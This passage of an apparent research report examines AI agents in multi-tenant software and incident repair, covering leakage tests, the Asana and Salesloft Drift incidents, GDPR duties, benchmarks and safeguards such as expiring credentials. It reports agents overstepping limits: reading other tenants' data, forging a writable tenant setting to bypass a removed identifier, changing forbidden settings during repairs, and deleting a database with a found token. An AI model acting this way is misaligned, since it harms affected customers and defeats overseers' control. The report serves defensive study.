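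- **Model caches.** Servers that run language models save work by sharing intermediate results between requests that begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in agent tools, cites research showing that this sharing can leak prompts. Exploiting it takes deliberate effort, unlike the other two.

### One name, two bakeries

Suppose both bakeries supply a café owner called Hannah Keller. The first bakery's owner opens a support ticket because Keller says she never received her March invoice. The invoicing company's agent searches for her name using an account that can read every tenant's data, and the second bakery's record comes up first because it is more complete. The agent reads that Keller changed her email address in February and owes €640, and posts both facts in the first bakery's ticket.

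The first bakery now knows that a competitor supplies Keller and how much she owes that competitor. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent found the right person. Several checks could have prevented the disclosure.

| Layer | Check | Effect on the search for Keller | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login token | The token for this ticket covers only the first bakery | The agent has no right to the second bakery's record | Support staff use a login that covers every tenant |
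| Tool | The search accepts a name but no tenant identifier | The model cannot ask for the second bakery | The search covers all tenants by default |
| Database | A row-level rule returns only the first bakery's rows | The search returns one record | The rule does not cover a shared customer table |
| Memory and document search | The system filters by tenant before the model sees any text | The second bakery's old tickets stay out of the answer | Somebody stored the text without noting its owner |
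| Ticket system | A fixed program compares the data's owner with the ticket's owner | The program blocks the reply | The program cannot tell where the model got its facts |

The database rule is the most valuable of these because it works whatever the model requests, but it depends on the token, which is often too broad. Baig and colleagues aim to guarantee that an agent sees only the tenants its login covers. If a support login covers every tenant, that guarantee still allows the Keller disclosure. To prevent that, the invoicing company would have to issue a new token for each ticket, limited to the bakery that opened it.

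Hiding personal details in the agent's results would help only a little. The hotel system masks contact details and dates of birth in everything its tools return, but leaves guests' names visible because front-desk staff need them. The same masking would have hidden Keller's email address but not her debt.

### What happened in tests

Arceo and Narsing tested document search with three invented tenants, each with 100 documents. In each configuration, they ran 300 searches in which a user from one tenant looked for another tenant's material. Without a tenant check, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one passage the user had no right to see, because a search engine ranks documents by relevance, regardless of who may read them. With the check, none of the searches returned such a passage.

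The check also stopped all 90 prompts that contained hostile instructions. Without it, 62% to 80% of those prompts obtained another tenant's data, a lower rate than for the plain searches. The hostile wording was unnecessary because the search engine returned the documents to anyone who asked about the right subject. However, the plain searches were designed to find other tenants' documents, so the 98% figure does not estimate how often ordinary support questions would leak data.

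The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to answer. It can do more harm to the search results. Some databases can apply the tenant filter only after picking the best matches. In one such database, the search found 100% of the right passages in a collection of 100 but only 0.2% in a collection of 50,000, because other tenants' documents took up nearly all the top matches. An engineer might respond to such poor results by removing the filter. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, which avoids the problem.

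Baig and colleagues tested the tenant identifier in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials, the model had both a plausible reason to look at a tenant outside its task and a tool that accepted a tenant identifier. It tried to read the other tenant's data in 26 of them. Each time, the server correctly validated the identifier and returned the data.

The researchers then removed the identifier from the tool, so that no valid request could name another tenant. In 12 of 56 trials the agent still got the data by forging the setting that recorded which tenant it was serving, which the test had left writable. Besides removing the identifier, the system therefore has to take the tenant from a signed token that the agent cannot alter.

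Stricter separation worked better in a smaller test. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) reports that no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data when each tenant had its own isolated model instance. The test covered only attacks made by prompting the model, so it doesn't show whether this separation prevents leaks through shared logs or stolen database passwords.

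These results are fairly strong evidence that the protection should sit outside the model. Models often cross the boundary between tenants when a tool lets them, but outside checks stop them if the model cannot change the inputs to those checks.

### Asana and Salesloft Drift

Two well-documented incidents from 2025 involved AI products and many companies' data, but an agent's own choice caused neither.

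Asana sells software for tracking work. On 1 May 2025 it released a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI applications call tools and fetch data. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users at another, according to the customer notice quoted by UpGuard (2025), a security company. Asana said the bug was not the result of a hack, and there was no indication that anyone had viewed the exposed data. Each user's permissions limited the exposure, but according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, it could still have included discussions and uploaded files.

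The error was in Asana's code. A customer's agent may have received another company's tasks, but only because the server sent them. According to Lyons, a reporter at The Register, Asana's incident report does not describe the coding error, so outsiders cannot tell which layer failed. Asana described the server's downtime from 5 to 17 June as maintenance in its status entries, as copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

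Asana asked customers to check the data they had recently obtained from the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. A company can do little else after a disclosure, and this request relies on the goodwill of whoever received the data.

Salesloft's sales software includes Drift, an AI chat agent for companies' websites. Drift connected to its customers' other systems using OAuth tokens, which let one service act on an account in another without a password. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that an intruder entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens.

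From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, which businesses use to store customer records. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the intruder then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

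Drift's language model appears to have played no part in the theft. The intruder used ordinary programs, including one named "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher". The data went to a thief rather than another tenant, so this was not strictly cross-tenant data movement. The case still matters because Drift held keys to hundreds of tenants in one place, much like a support agent whose service account can access every tenant's data. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) observes that customers probably thought of Drift as just another approved app, when in practice the security of their Salesforce data depended on the security of Salesloft's cloud.

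Narrower tokens would limit such a loss. Asana now issues tokens that work only on its MCP server, so a thief could not use one on the rest of Asana's interface.

In the accidents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS, agents were blamed for destroying data, not for giving it to another customer. None of these cases shows an agent deciding on its own to move data between tenants. That is only weak evidence that agents rarely do it, because such a leak triggers no alarm and the affected customer may never hear of it.

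### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data for the controller. Each bakery is normally the controller of its customers' details, and the invoicing company is its processor.

A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's "documented instructions", unless the law requires otherwise. The second bakery never instructed anyone to put Keller's debt in the first bakery's ticket, and a request from the first bakery is no substitute. The company that runs the agent is responsible for following this rule, even if the agent chose the record. A processor that decides for itself what to use the data for can also take on a controller's liability for that use.

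Accidental disclosure counts as a personal data breach under the GDPR, just as theft does. The invoicing company must tell the second bakery without undue delay once it becomes aware of the breach. The bakery, which had no part in the mistake, must then notify its data-protection authority, within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to Keller is high, the bakery must tell her too.

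The regulation sets no fixed deadline for processors to give notice. Asana notified customers on 16 June, twelve days after it found the bug. Whether that was legally prompt enough would depend on when Asana knew the bug had exposed personal data, which is unclear from its notice.

Moving data can also mean sending it abroad. The GDPR allows transfers outside the European Economic Area only on certain grounds, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract terms. If the first bakery's account is in Frankfurt and the account it is merging with is in Singapore, the merger needs one of these grounds. An agent that sends the records to a language model hosted in another country might need one too, even if no data moves between tenants.

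These GDPR rules let a company use software to carry out a transfer if the right controller gave the instruction and the company can prove it. The GDPR covers only information about people, so a bakery's wholesale price list is mostly outside it. The bakery would have to rely on its contract with the invoicing company to protect that list.

### Labels that follow the data

Most of the checks in the Keller example act before the model reads anything, so they cannot help once the second bakery's record is in the model's text. *Information-flow control*, an old idea in computer security, is meant to handle that case by attaching a label to each piece of data and keeping it attached as the data moves. Keller's record would have the label "second bakery". Anything the agent derived from it, such as a summary, would inherit the label, and a fixed program would block the agent from posting the summary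 in the first bakery's ticket.

A language model mixes everything it reads. If it reads a record from each of two tenants, nobody can tell which sentence of its answer came from which record, so the safe course is to label the whole answer as containing both tenants' data. An agent that works for a few hours may accumulate so many of these labels that it can't send anything to anyone.

One defence keeps most of the data away from the model that makes the decisions. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), one model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A second model, which cannot call tools, extracts values from the untrusted text. The program passes those values between steps, while an interpreter labels each one with its source and who may see it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues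 at Microsoft, 2025) takes a similar approach, hiding some data from the planning model and using fixed rules to enforce the labels.

The system built by Debenedetti and colleagues solved 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of simulated office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The benchmark tests resistance to hostile instructions, so this seven-point loss might be larger or smaller for a support agent dealing with hundreds of tenants. Arceo and Narsing use a simpler form of labelling. Their system records each document's owner when the document is stored and checks the owner during a search. They assume that the model may leak any document it receives after that check.

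The company also has to decide whose data a record contains before a program can enforce labels on it. In the shared hotel registry, one hotel may have created a guest's record and another may have updated it after a later stay. A label naming only the first hotel would block the second from using its own guest's details, while a label naming both would let each see what the other wrote.

### A fixed program with both tenants' consent

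A company could avoid most of these problems by letting the agent start a transfer but not design it. If one bakery bought another, for example, both owners would sign a request naming the two accounts and the kinds of record to copy. A migration program that engineers had reviewed and tested would do the copying. The agent could check that the accounts were ready, start the program at a quiet hour and explain any errors. On this view, a ban on agents moving data is too broad, because the agent has no more influence over the data than a timer would.

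The argument is sound as long as the two accounts come from the signed request. If the model fills them in, the program is just another tool that accepts a tenant identifier from the model. In Baig and colleagues' test, the server accepted all 26 wrong identifiers.

The program can also make most of the transfer reversible. Copying invoices discloses nothing until someone at the destination can read them. The program could first count the records in a dry run, then copy them into a locked area of the new account and confirm that every one belonged to the bakery being bought. Until a person unlocks that area, the company can delete the copy and start again. Only the unlocking is irreversible, so that step most needs a person's approval.

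Fixed programs also have faults, as Asana's bug in ordinary code showed. A migration program that followed every link in a shared customer table would copy other tenants' records every time it ran. But engineers can find such a fault in a rehearsal and correct it for all later transfers, whereas correcting an agent's choice in one ticket does little to prevent a similar mistake in the next.

Some transfers will be too unusual for an existing program to handle. For these, Yang and colleagues propose that an agent try out its approach in a sandbox and then write its plan as a program. Other software could then test the program and check it against formal rules, including privacy requirements, before it runs on real systems. They have sketched this design but not tested it. A new program also lacks the track record of one that has already moved fifty customers' data, so an engineer should read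 it before it runs.

Consent from both tenants has limits too. It gives the invoicing company its documented instructions, but the two bakeries still owe duties to the people in their records and may need to tell them that a new company holds their details. Consent is also impractical for support work, because nobody would ask two bakeries to sign a request over one missing invoice. Support work rarely needs another tenant's data anyway. The agent could have answered the question about Keller from the first bakery's own records.

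## Whether agents repair incidents well enough to act alone

An agent's speed is most useful during an outage, but published figures rarely show whether its repairs are good enough. The agent has to find the cause, choose a mitigation and carry it out, and most figures cover only one of these tasks. In the 3:47 a.m. outage, it might correctly trace the climbing memory use to a recent release, then restart the service when only a rollback would have kept memory down. Or it might choose the rollback but declare the incident over while the old version was still starting up.

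### From a correct diagnosis to a working repair

Agents fail on some incidents at each of these steps. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran real applications on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, and broke them in 90 ways. Claude Code, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed 72.6% of the faults correctly. It both diagnosed and repaired 60.7%, so about one in six correct diagnoses did not lead to a working repair.

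Agents also repair faults they have misunderstood. STRATUS, a team of specialised agents built by Chen and colleagues and also running on Sonnet 4.6, had the highest repair rate in the same test, 78.5%. About 30% of its repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes it matched a symptom to a remedy that happened to work, and sometimes it noticed that the fault persisted and tried something else. Such repairs are enough to mitigate an incident, but the fault may return if nobody finds the real cause.

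Agents often choose the wrong remedy even after diagnosing an incident correctly. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites the R2Act benchmark, in which 39.5% to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents received an invalid recovery action.

Their own experiment is the best evidence on how well agents carry out repairs. They tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 20 faults, in 3,000 trials. In 1,638 trials, the agent took every action in the reference solution, yet 41% of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, often because a backlog or corrupted records remained. In nearly all the others, the agent broke a safety rule. For example, some agents fixed a database connection pool and then raised its size past the permitted limit.

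Agents that made no further changes after a complete fix passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that kept making changes. For the eight models with five reasoning-effort settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost per trial more than doubled.

Some engineers therefore separate diagnosis from repair. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a diagnosis agent with read-only access and recommends making command proposals a separate function that requires explicit authorisation.

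### What the benchmarks count as repaired

The best repair rate varies from 2.4% to 83% across recent live benchmarks, mostly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and in what counts as a repair.

| Test | Date | Faults | What counts as repaired | Best repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab and ITBench problems, rerun in SREGym | May 2026 | 34 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 83%, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 |
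| All of SREGym | May 2026 | 90 | The same | 78.5%, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 |
| SRE-Marathon | September 2026 | About 60 per run | The agent fixes the fault within minutes, while others are active | 2.4%, a fixed script |
| Incident-Arena | October 2026 | 20 | Service recovers under traffic, the fix lasts, and nothing off-limits changes | About 65%, GPT-6 Astra |

The older benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench have more lenient rules. AIOpsLab accepts a repair if every service is running afterwards, and ITBench accepts one if the alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that simply restarts programs can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect, so a high score on ITBench may reflect repeated restarts. SREGym checks the system itself instead of the alert.

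The SREGym figures come from runs without background noise. Adding small unrelated faults cut STRATUS's repair rate from 78.5% to 61.1% but hardly changed Claude Code's. Unfamiliar failures were also harder. On 13 problems of types missing from the older benchmarks, such as disk errors and self-sustaining overloads, STRATUS repaired 59% and both diagnosed and repaired only 18%. All these models are several months old, so a current one might do better.

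Incident-Arena is stricter and tests newer models. After the agent finishes, a fixed program sends fresh traffic for three minutes, restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent stayed within its permissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed about 65% of trials at its best setting and averaged 59% across all settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 54%. Fu and colleagues chose tasks to expose weaknesses in leading models, so these rates probably understate how often the agents would fix an ordinary incident. They ran only three trials per task at each setting, and 13 of the 20 tasks involve the same application.

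In 448 trials, or about 15%, the agent failed after changing a setting that the task did not allow it to change. Such a change can start a second outage, whereas an agent that gives up after an hour only wastes the company's time.

In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can cope with many faults at once. They injected about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at a time, and removed each one after four to twelve minutes. The best method located 49% of the faults. A rule-based runbook with no language model had the highest repair rate, but on average it left service worse than doing nothing would have. Several agents also made service worse.

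Agents may be able to repair more than one fault in forty under other conditions. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, ran each agent every two minutes with a 110-second limit, and deliberately set a higher rate of faults than most companies face. A human engineer might also have repaired very few in that time. But the result is still a reason not to assume that an agent that can repair single faults can handle a major outage, when several things are usually wrong.

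Few of these studies compare agents with people. An exception is DBA-Bench, a test of live database repair that Fu and colleagues cite. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, and the best automated method repaired 17.9%. The gap may differ on other systems, and the administrators also failed to safely repair nearly 7% of the scenarios.

### AWS's figures from the preview

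AWS DevOps Agent seems to do far better than any of these agents. In InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation*, Sebastian Korfmann, a co-creator of Agentic Hamburg, says preview customers reported up to 75% shorter repairs and 94% root-cause accuracy.

The agent could not yet change live systems, so neither figure measures its repairs. The 94% covers only diagnosis, the first of the three tasks. If an agent diagnosed 94% of faults correctly, and repaired correctly and incorrectly diagnosed faults at the same rates as STRATUS did in SREGym, it would repair about 88% of all faults. This is only a rough estimate, because AWS's customers had different incidents and may have been more lenient about what counted as a correct diagnosis.

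The 75% is a maximum, so it does not show what a typical customer gained, and it comes from people repairing faults with the agent's help. The published claim omits the number of incidents and any comparison with similar incidents that engineers handled without the agent. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) raises the same problem with open-source tools, whose reported accuracy usually comes from live use with no comparison against the same tool with its language model switched off. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the agent helped or the incidents were easy to fix.

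High accuracy doesn't necessarily save much time. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud reliability, describes an agent called XiHe that assisted with more than 3,000 incidents over a year. It reportedly reached 94.6% accuracy and cut the time to find the cause by 25.8%. This suggests that accuracy of about 94% doesn't by itself imply a 75% saving, though the two products' savings aren't directly comparable because finding the cause is only part of a repair.

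### Rehearsing a repair before making it

If agents sometimes choose harmful repairs, a company could test each repair before it reaches production. Cai, Yu and colleagues built GuardedAct, a system that treats every repair from a language model as untrusted code (*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, 2026).

The model receives a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements. It then ranks possible repairs from a list of five: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the request rate, and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tests each one in a simplified copy of the system, which replays the last five minutes of measurements and simulates the next 60 seconds.

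The rehearsal gives each repair a blast-radius score, *B*. GuardedAct looks at every service within three steps of the target, estimates how likely the repair is to degrade it, and weights that by the service's traffic. It then combines the score with *r*, a number from 0 to 1 for how easily an action of that type can be undone:

rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs being considered. GuardedAct carries out the repair if the confidence is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. Configuration rollbacks have an *r* of 0.90, while restarts have an *r* of only 0.10.

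Dividing by *B*max makes the gate inconsistent. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 0.4. If the worst alternative scores 1.0, the restart gets a confidence score of 0.64 and goes ahead. If the worst alternative scores 0.5, the restart gets 0.28 and a person must decide. The restart is equally dangerous in both cases, but it passes when the model's output also includes a much worse action. A fixed scale for the blast radius would avoid this.

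Cai and colleagues compared GuardedAct with three baselines on a test cluster running a demonstration social network. They injected five kinds of fault, each 100 times.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Model limited to the five repairs | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Previously unaffected services degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
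| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Restricting the model to five repairs accounts for more than half of the fall in collateral damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%, and a company could do that without building a copy of its system. The rehearsal and the gate account for the rest, but GuardedAct also sent 35% of actions to a person. The recovery rate does not separate those cases from the ones it handled alone, and the average recovery time of about a minute is hardly long enough to include a realistic wait for an engineer.

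Two of the paper's findings also conflict. Removing the gate reportedly lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, but lowering its threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 raised recovery from 65% to 94%. The lower threshold makes the gate so permissive that the system should behave much as it does without one.

The rehearsal would probably also miss that a restart destroys unsaved invoices, because the copy replays measurements and contains no invoices. It can, however, show that a restart would overload a neighbouring service.

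### Letting the agent decline

GuardedAct decides whether to allow a repair after the model has proposed it. In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead include declining to repair among the options their program chooses from. It can select from twelve repairs, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or do nothing.

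During training, the program earns 1 point for resolving an incident, earns nothing for a partial fix or an escalation, and loses points for a repair that fails or makes matters worse. It has to maximise its score while keeping such false repairs below the researchers' limit of 10%. This makes escalating the better choice unless a repair will probably work.

Before choosing a repair, the program checks each option against separate limits on blast radius, irreversibility and the program's own uncertainty. Dai and colleagues explain that a single overall score could let a high chance of success offset a risk that the company would never accept. In their example, restarting a database and clearing a cache may both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a larger blast radius (0.70 versus 0.10) and lower reversibility (0.25 versus 0.98).

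In one test case, a network fault cut off a payment service. A fixed runbook selected a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The new program rejected the restart because its irreversibility score was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. It drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

The researchers tested the program on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services, and trained it on the decisions of a simulated operator. The fixed runbook resolved 76.1% of incidents and made false repairs in 18.3%. The new program resolved 78.6% and made false repairs in 11.2%. An ungated language model did worse than both, resolving 72.4% and making false repairs in 21.4%.

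The improvement in safety comes mostly from handing incidents to people. The program escalated 36.5% of its decisions, while the runbook escalated none, and the program's success rate includes incidents that a person then resolved. If the false-repair rate covers all incidents, at least 17.6% of the program's own repairs were wrong, about the same as for the runbook. Escalation is still useful, but it requires someone to be available.

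The program also exceeded its own limit on false repairs. It made them in 11.2% of cases with the limit at 10%, and in 7.8% with the limit at 5%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee, so a company that sets a limit of 5% should measure the actual rate of false repairs before relying on that limit.

The program also escalates less when the engineers on call are busy, to save their attention for ambiguous cases. But they are often busy because of a large outage, when a wrong repair can do the most damage.

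### A system in service at Microsoft

The third system has worked on real incidents. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works for Microsoft Azure Networking, describes how a group of agents repairs the network of a major cloud provider.

One agent classifies the incident and decides whether the system can handle it. A second writes a plan that includes conditions for success and for giving up. A third saves the current state of the network device and makes the changes. A fourth checks the result, watches for the problem to return and triggers a rollback if needed. Fixed programs limit which devices the agents may touch, how many at once and how fast. Before a device goes out of service, these programs confirm that other devices can take over its work.

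The system has five levels of autonomy and can promote or demote an agent separately for each kind of incident, much as Google does with AI Operator. If an agent's failures on one kind of incident pass a threshold, it automatically loses authority over incidents of that kind.

Malik reports that the agents resolved over 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help, in minutes instead of hours. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of those actions affected customers. Malik compares these results only with earlier work by human engineers.

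These are the best results of the three and the only ones from live service, but they are also the hardest to check. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, so readers can't tell how many repairs the record without customer harm covers. The system also handles only some kinds of incident, and engineers building such a system naturally start with the easy ones. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* found the same weakness throughout the field, where every report from live service comes from the operator that built the agent, and none has been independently replicated. One of those reports gives an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year.

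### What undo can restore

Malik's system requires every action to be reversible. STRATUS relies on the same idea, which Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. When a repair fails, STRATUS undoes it and tries another, so a failed attempt should leave the system no worse off. On AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many problems as earlier agents. Clark and colleagues credit this undoing and retrying for STRATUS's high repair rate in SREGym. It made an average of about 1.9 attempts there after a correct diagnosis and 3.8 after a wrong one.

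The guarantee depends on every undo working and on nobody else changing the same settings in the meantime. It also doesn't cover disruption to customers during each failed attempt. Three wrong restarts may leave the invoicing software in the same state as before, but the bakeries would have lost service three more times.

One way an agent can undo a change is to restore a *snapshot*, a copy of the state saved beforehand. This works well for settings, which rarely change by themselves, but badly for busy databases. For example, restoring an invoice database at 4:10 a.m. from a 3:40 snapshot also removes every invoice issued in between.

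*Soft deletion* hides data, then erases it after a delay, such as the 48 hours Railway uses. It fails if nobody notices the mistake in time, and it doesn't free space when a full disk caused the outage. A backup can serve the same purpose, but not if it is deleted along with the original, as PocketOS's was.

When an agent's action can't be undone, a company can offset it with a *compensating action*, such as a refund if the agent charges a customer twice. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes logging every step an agent takes and which later steps depend on it, so that after a failure the system rolls back or replans only the affected part. Someone still has to design the compensation for each kind of action.

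Rollback often fails when a release has changed the format of stored data. Suppose a new version of the invoicing software splits the tax field into two, for national and local tax, and runs for an hour before memory use climbs. If an agent rolls back to the old version, that version cannot read the last hour's invoices. Engineers can avoid this by releasing the change in stages, so that both versions can read both formats for a while, but the agent cannot add that precaution during the outage.

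A rollback can't recall messages that have already been sent. If a faulty repair makes the software resend last month's payment reminders, the cafés will still have the emails even if the agent restores every server. The company can apologize, but some cafés may already have paid twice.

In 507 failed Incident-Arena trials, the agent corrected the faulty setting but left duplicate or inconsistent records from the fault. One remedy is to check changes before making them permanent. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes this for agents that work with data, requiring them to try again if a change fails validation. This helps with database records but not with restarts, which take effect immediately.

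### When fixed automation breaks what it maintains

Replacing the agent with a fixed program would not remove the danger. On 19 and 20 October 2025, ordinary automation took down DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on this database service.

Customers' software finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in a directory of network addresses. AWS kept that directory current with one program that wrote plans and several copies of another that applied them. According to AWS's account of the outage, one copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but a second copy then applied a much newer plan, which the slow copy overwrote with its old one. The second copy then deleted the old plan in a routine clean-up of outdated plans, although it was now in use, and this removed every address for the service.

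The automation could not repair the damage because the deletion had left its records inconsistent, so engineers had to restore the addresses by hand. DynamoDB was unavailable for nearly three hours, and related problems lasted into the afternoon. During the recovery, automatic health checks took working load balancers (machines that spread traffic across servers) out of service until engineers turned off automatic failover.

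Each program followed rules that were wrong for an unusual sequence of events. An agent could make the same mistake by checking memory use at 3:50 and restarting the service at 3:58, after someone else had fixed the problem. Checking again immediately before acting would reduce that risk for both agents and rule-based programs.

The outage is evidence against assuming that a program is safe because engineers could review it in advance. It doesn't show that agents are as safe as such programs, because AWS could switch off the faulty automation worldwide and correct the rule for every later run.

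### When acting alone pays

The remaining difficulty is how often an agent must be right before it should act without waiting. Suppose a person would always choose the right repair but takes longer to respond. Compared with waiting, a right repair by the agent saves an amount *S*, and a wrong one costs an extra amount *H*. If *p* is the chance that the agent is right, acting alone gains *pS* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. That is positive when

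*p* > *H* / (*H* + *S*)

The figures below are illustrative. If an outage costs the invoicing company $1,000 a minute and the engineer takes 30 minutes longer than the agent, *S* is $30,000. If a wrong repair costs $120,000, the agent must be right more than 80% of the time. If a wrong repair destroys records and costs $3 million, that threshold rises to 99%.

People also make mistakes, which lowers the threshold. If the engineer chooses a wrong repair with probability *e*, and her mistake also costs *H*, the threshold becomes (1 − *e*) × *H* / (*H* + *S*).

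| Engineer's error rate | Threshold if a wrong repair costs $120,000 | Threshold if it costs $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 99% |
| 5% | 76% | 94% |
| 10% | 72% | 89% |

Incident-Arena's best pass rate of about 65% is below all of these thresholds. The comparison is rough, because some of the failures were harmless and the tasks were deliberately hard. Malik's figure of over 90% would meet most of the thresholds, but it covers only familiar kinds of incident.

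The cost of a mistake affects the threshold far more than the engineer's error rate does. If an unnecessary restart of a service that stores no data costs $2,000, the agent needs to be right only about 6% of the time, and almost any agent in these tests would qualify. A reliable way to undo the action also lowers the threshold, because it reduces *H*. A company can therefore reasonably let a mediocre agent restart such a service but not let an excellent one restore a database.

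But the probability has to be for the incident at hand. An average success rate doesn't show the rare restart that destroys unsaved invoices, which is also when *H* is largest.

The saving, *S*, also depends on what the company would do if the agent didn't act alone. Suppose the agent diagnoses the fault and prepares a repair for the engineer to approve, which cuts her 30-minute delay by 75%. *S* then falls from $30,000 to $7,500, and the threshold for a $120,000 mistake rises from 80% to 94%. Good assistance therefore weakens the case for letting the agent act alone, unless nobody answers the page or the damage spreads before anyone can approve the repair.

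## What to require before granting each action

People who disagree about whether agents should act alone still tend to ask for similar safeguards, such as narrow permissions, a way to undo mistakes and a record of good decisions. A company can turn most of these into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent's credentials expire or whether anyone has recently restored a backup. These are easier to answer than whether the agent is safe enough.

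The table shows what the invoicing company could require before it lets an agent act without approval. P marks a condition from a published source, and I marks one inferred from the accidents and experiments. Some published conditions are general advice about agents or software and do not mention the specific action.

| Action | Access | Limit on damage | Way back | Evidence of reliability | Accountable person | Grounds for withdrawal |
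|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unattended deployment | Credentials that expire after one release (P) | Canary release (P) and a cap on releases per hour (I) | Automatic rollback (P) and proof that the old version can read new data (I) | A separate record for each type of change, with reverts counted as failures (P) | Named owner of the risk (P) | A measurement worsens past its limit, for example after a model upgrade (P) |
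| Cross-tenant data movement | Credentials for only the two tenants in a signed request (I) | Approved types of record and a maximum number (I) | A locked copy that nobody can read until a person releases it (I) | Rehearsals with invented tenants, and an ownership check on every record (I) | Named owner of the risk (P) and an approver at each tenant (I) | One record in the wrong tenant's space (I) |
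| Autonomous incident repair | Credentials that expire after one incident (P) | A short list of repairs and a cap per hour (P) | Automated rollback (P) and backups the agent cannot reach (I) | Sustained success on verified past incidents (P) | Owner of the affected service, who has opted in (P) | Too many failures on one kind of incident (P) |

Published conditions may not have been tested, and hardly any of these sources measure how much harm a condition prevents. The company should also judge each column separately, because a long clean record could hide a missing backup in a combined score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps its measures separate and sets the minimum results before testing starts.

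### Credentials that expire with the task

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, and a fresh permission check on every request. In the 3:47 a.m. outage, this could work as follows:

1. A fixed program confirms that the incident is open and looks up which repairs the agent may make.
2. It gives the agent a token that names one service, one operation and an expiry time, perhaps 15 minutes away.
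3. The server checks all three each time the agent uses the token.
4. The program cancels the token when the incident closes.

PocketOS's agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. A token that had expired weeks earlier would have been useless to it.

If the token expires halfway through a repair, the agent can neither finish nor undo what it started. The program that performs rollbacks should therefore have its own credential.

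Agents also pass work to other agents. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that permissions can only shrink with each handoff. If an engineer who can restart any service delegates to an agent that can restart only invoicing services, a helper started by that agent can never restart the payroll system. The design also considers an agent's earlier actions, so an agent that has read confidential records may lose permission to send messages outside the company for the rest of the session, even though each action would be acceptable alone. A prototype made these decisions in a few millionths of a second, but Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

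### Caps, backups and logs

A cap on changes per hour limits how far a repeated mistake can spread. The invoicing company might allow two restarts an hour for each service and five across the company, and send further requests to the engineer on call. A program outside the agents should count restarts across all of them, because ten agents allowed two restarts each could otherwise make twenty.

Such a cap would have quickly stopped the Anthropic agent that tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single request. A company therefore also has to limit how much each action can change, for example by refusing any request that affects more than 100 records.

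The requirements for unsupervised repair in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, include a limit on how often an agent may act. The survey also calls for scheduled audits of repeated actions. If an agent restarts the same service every night, the restarts may be hiding a memory leak.

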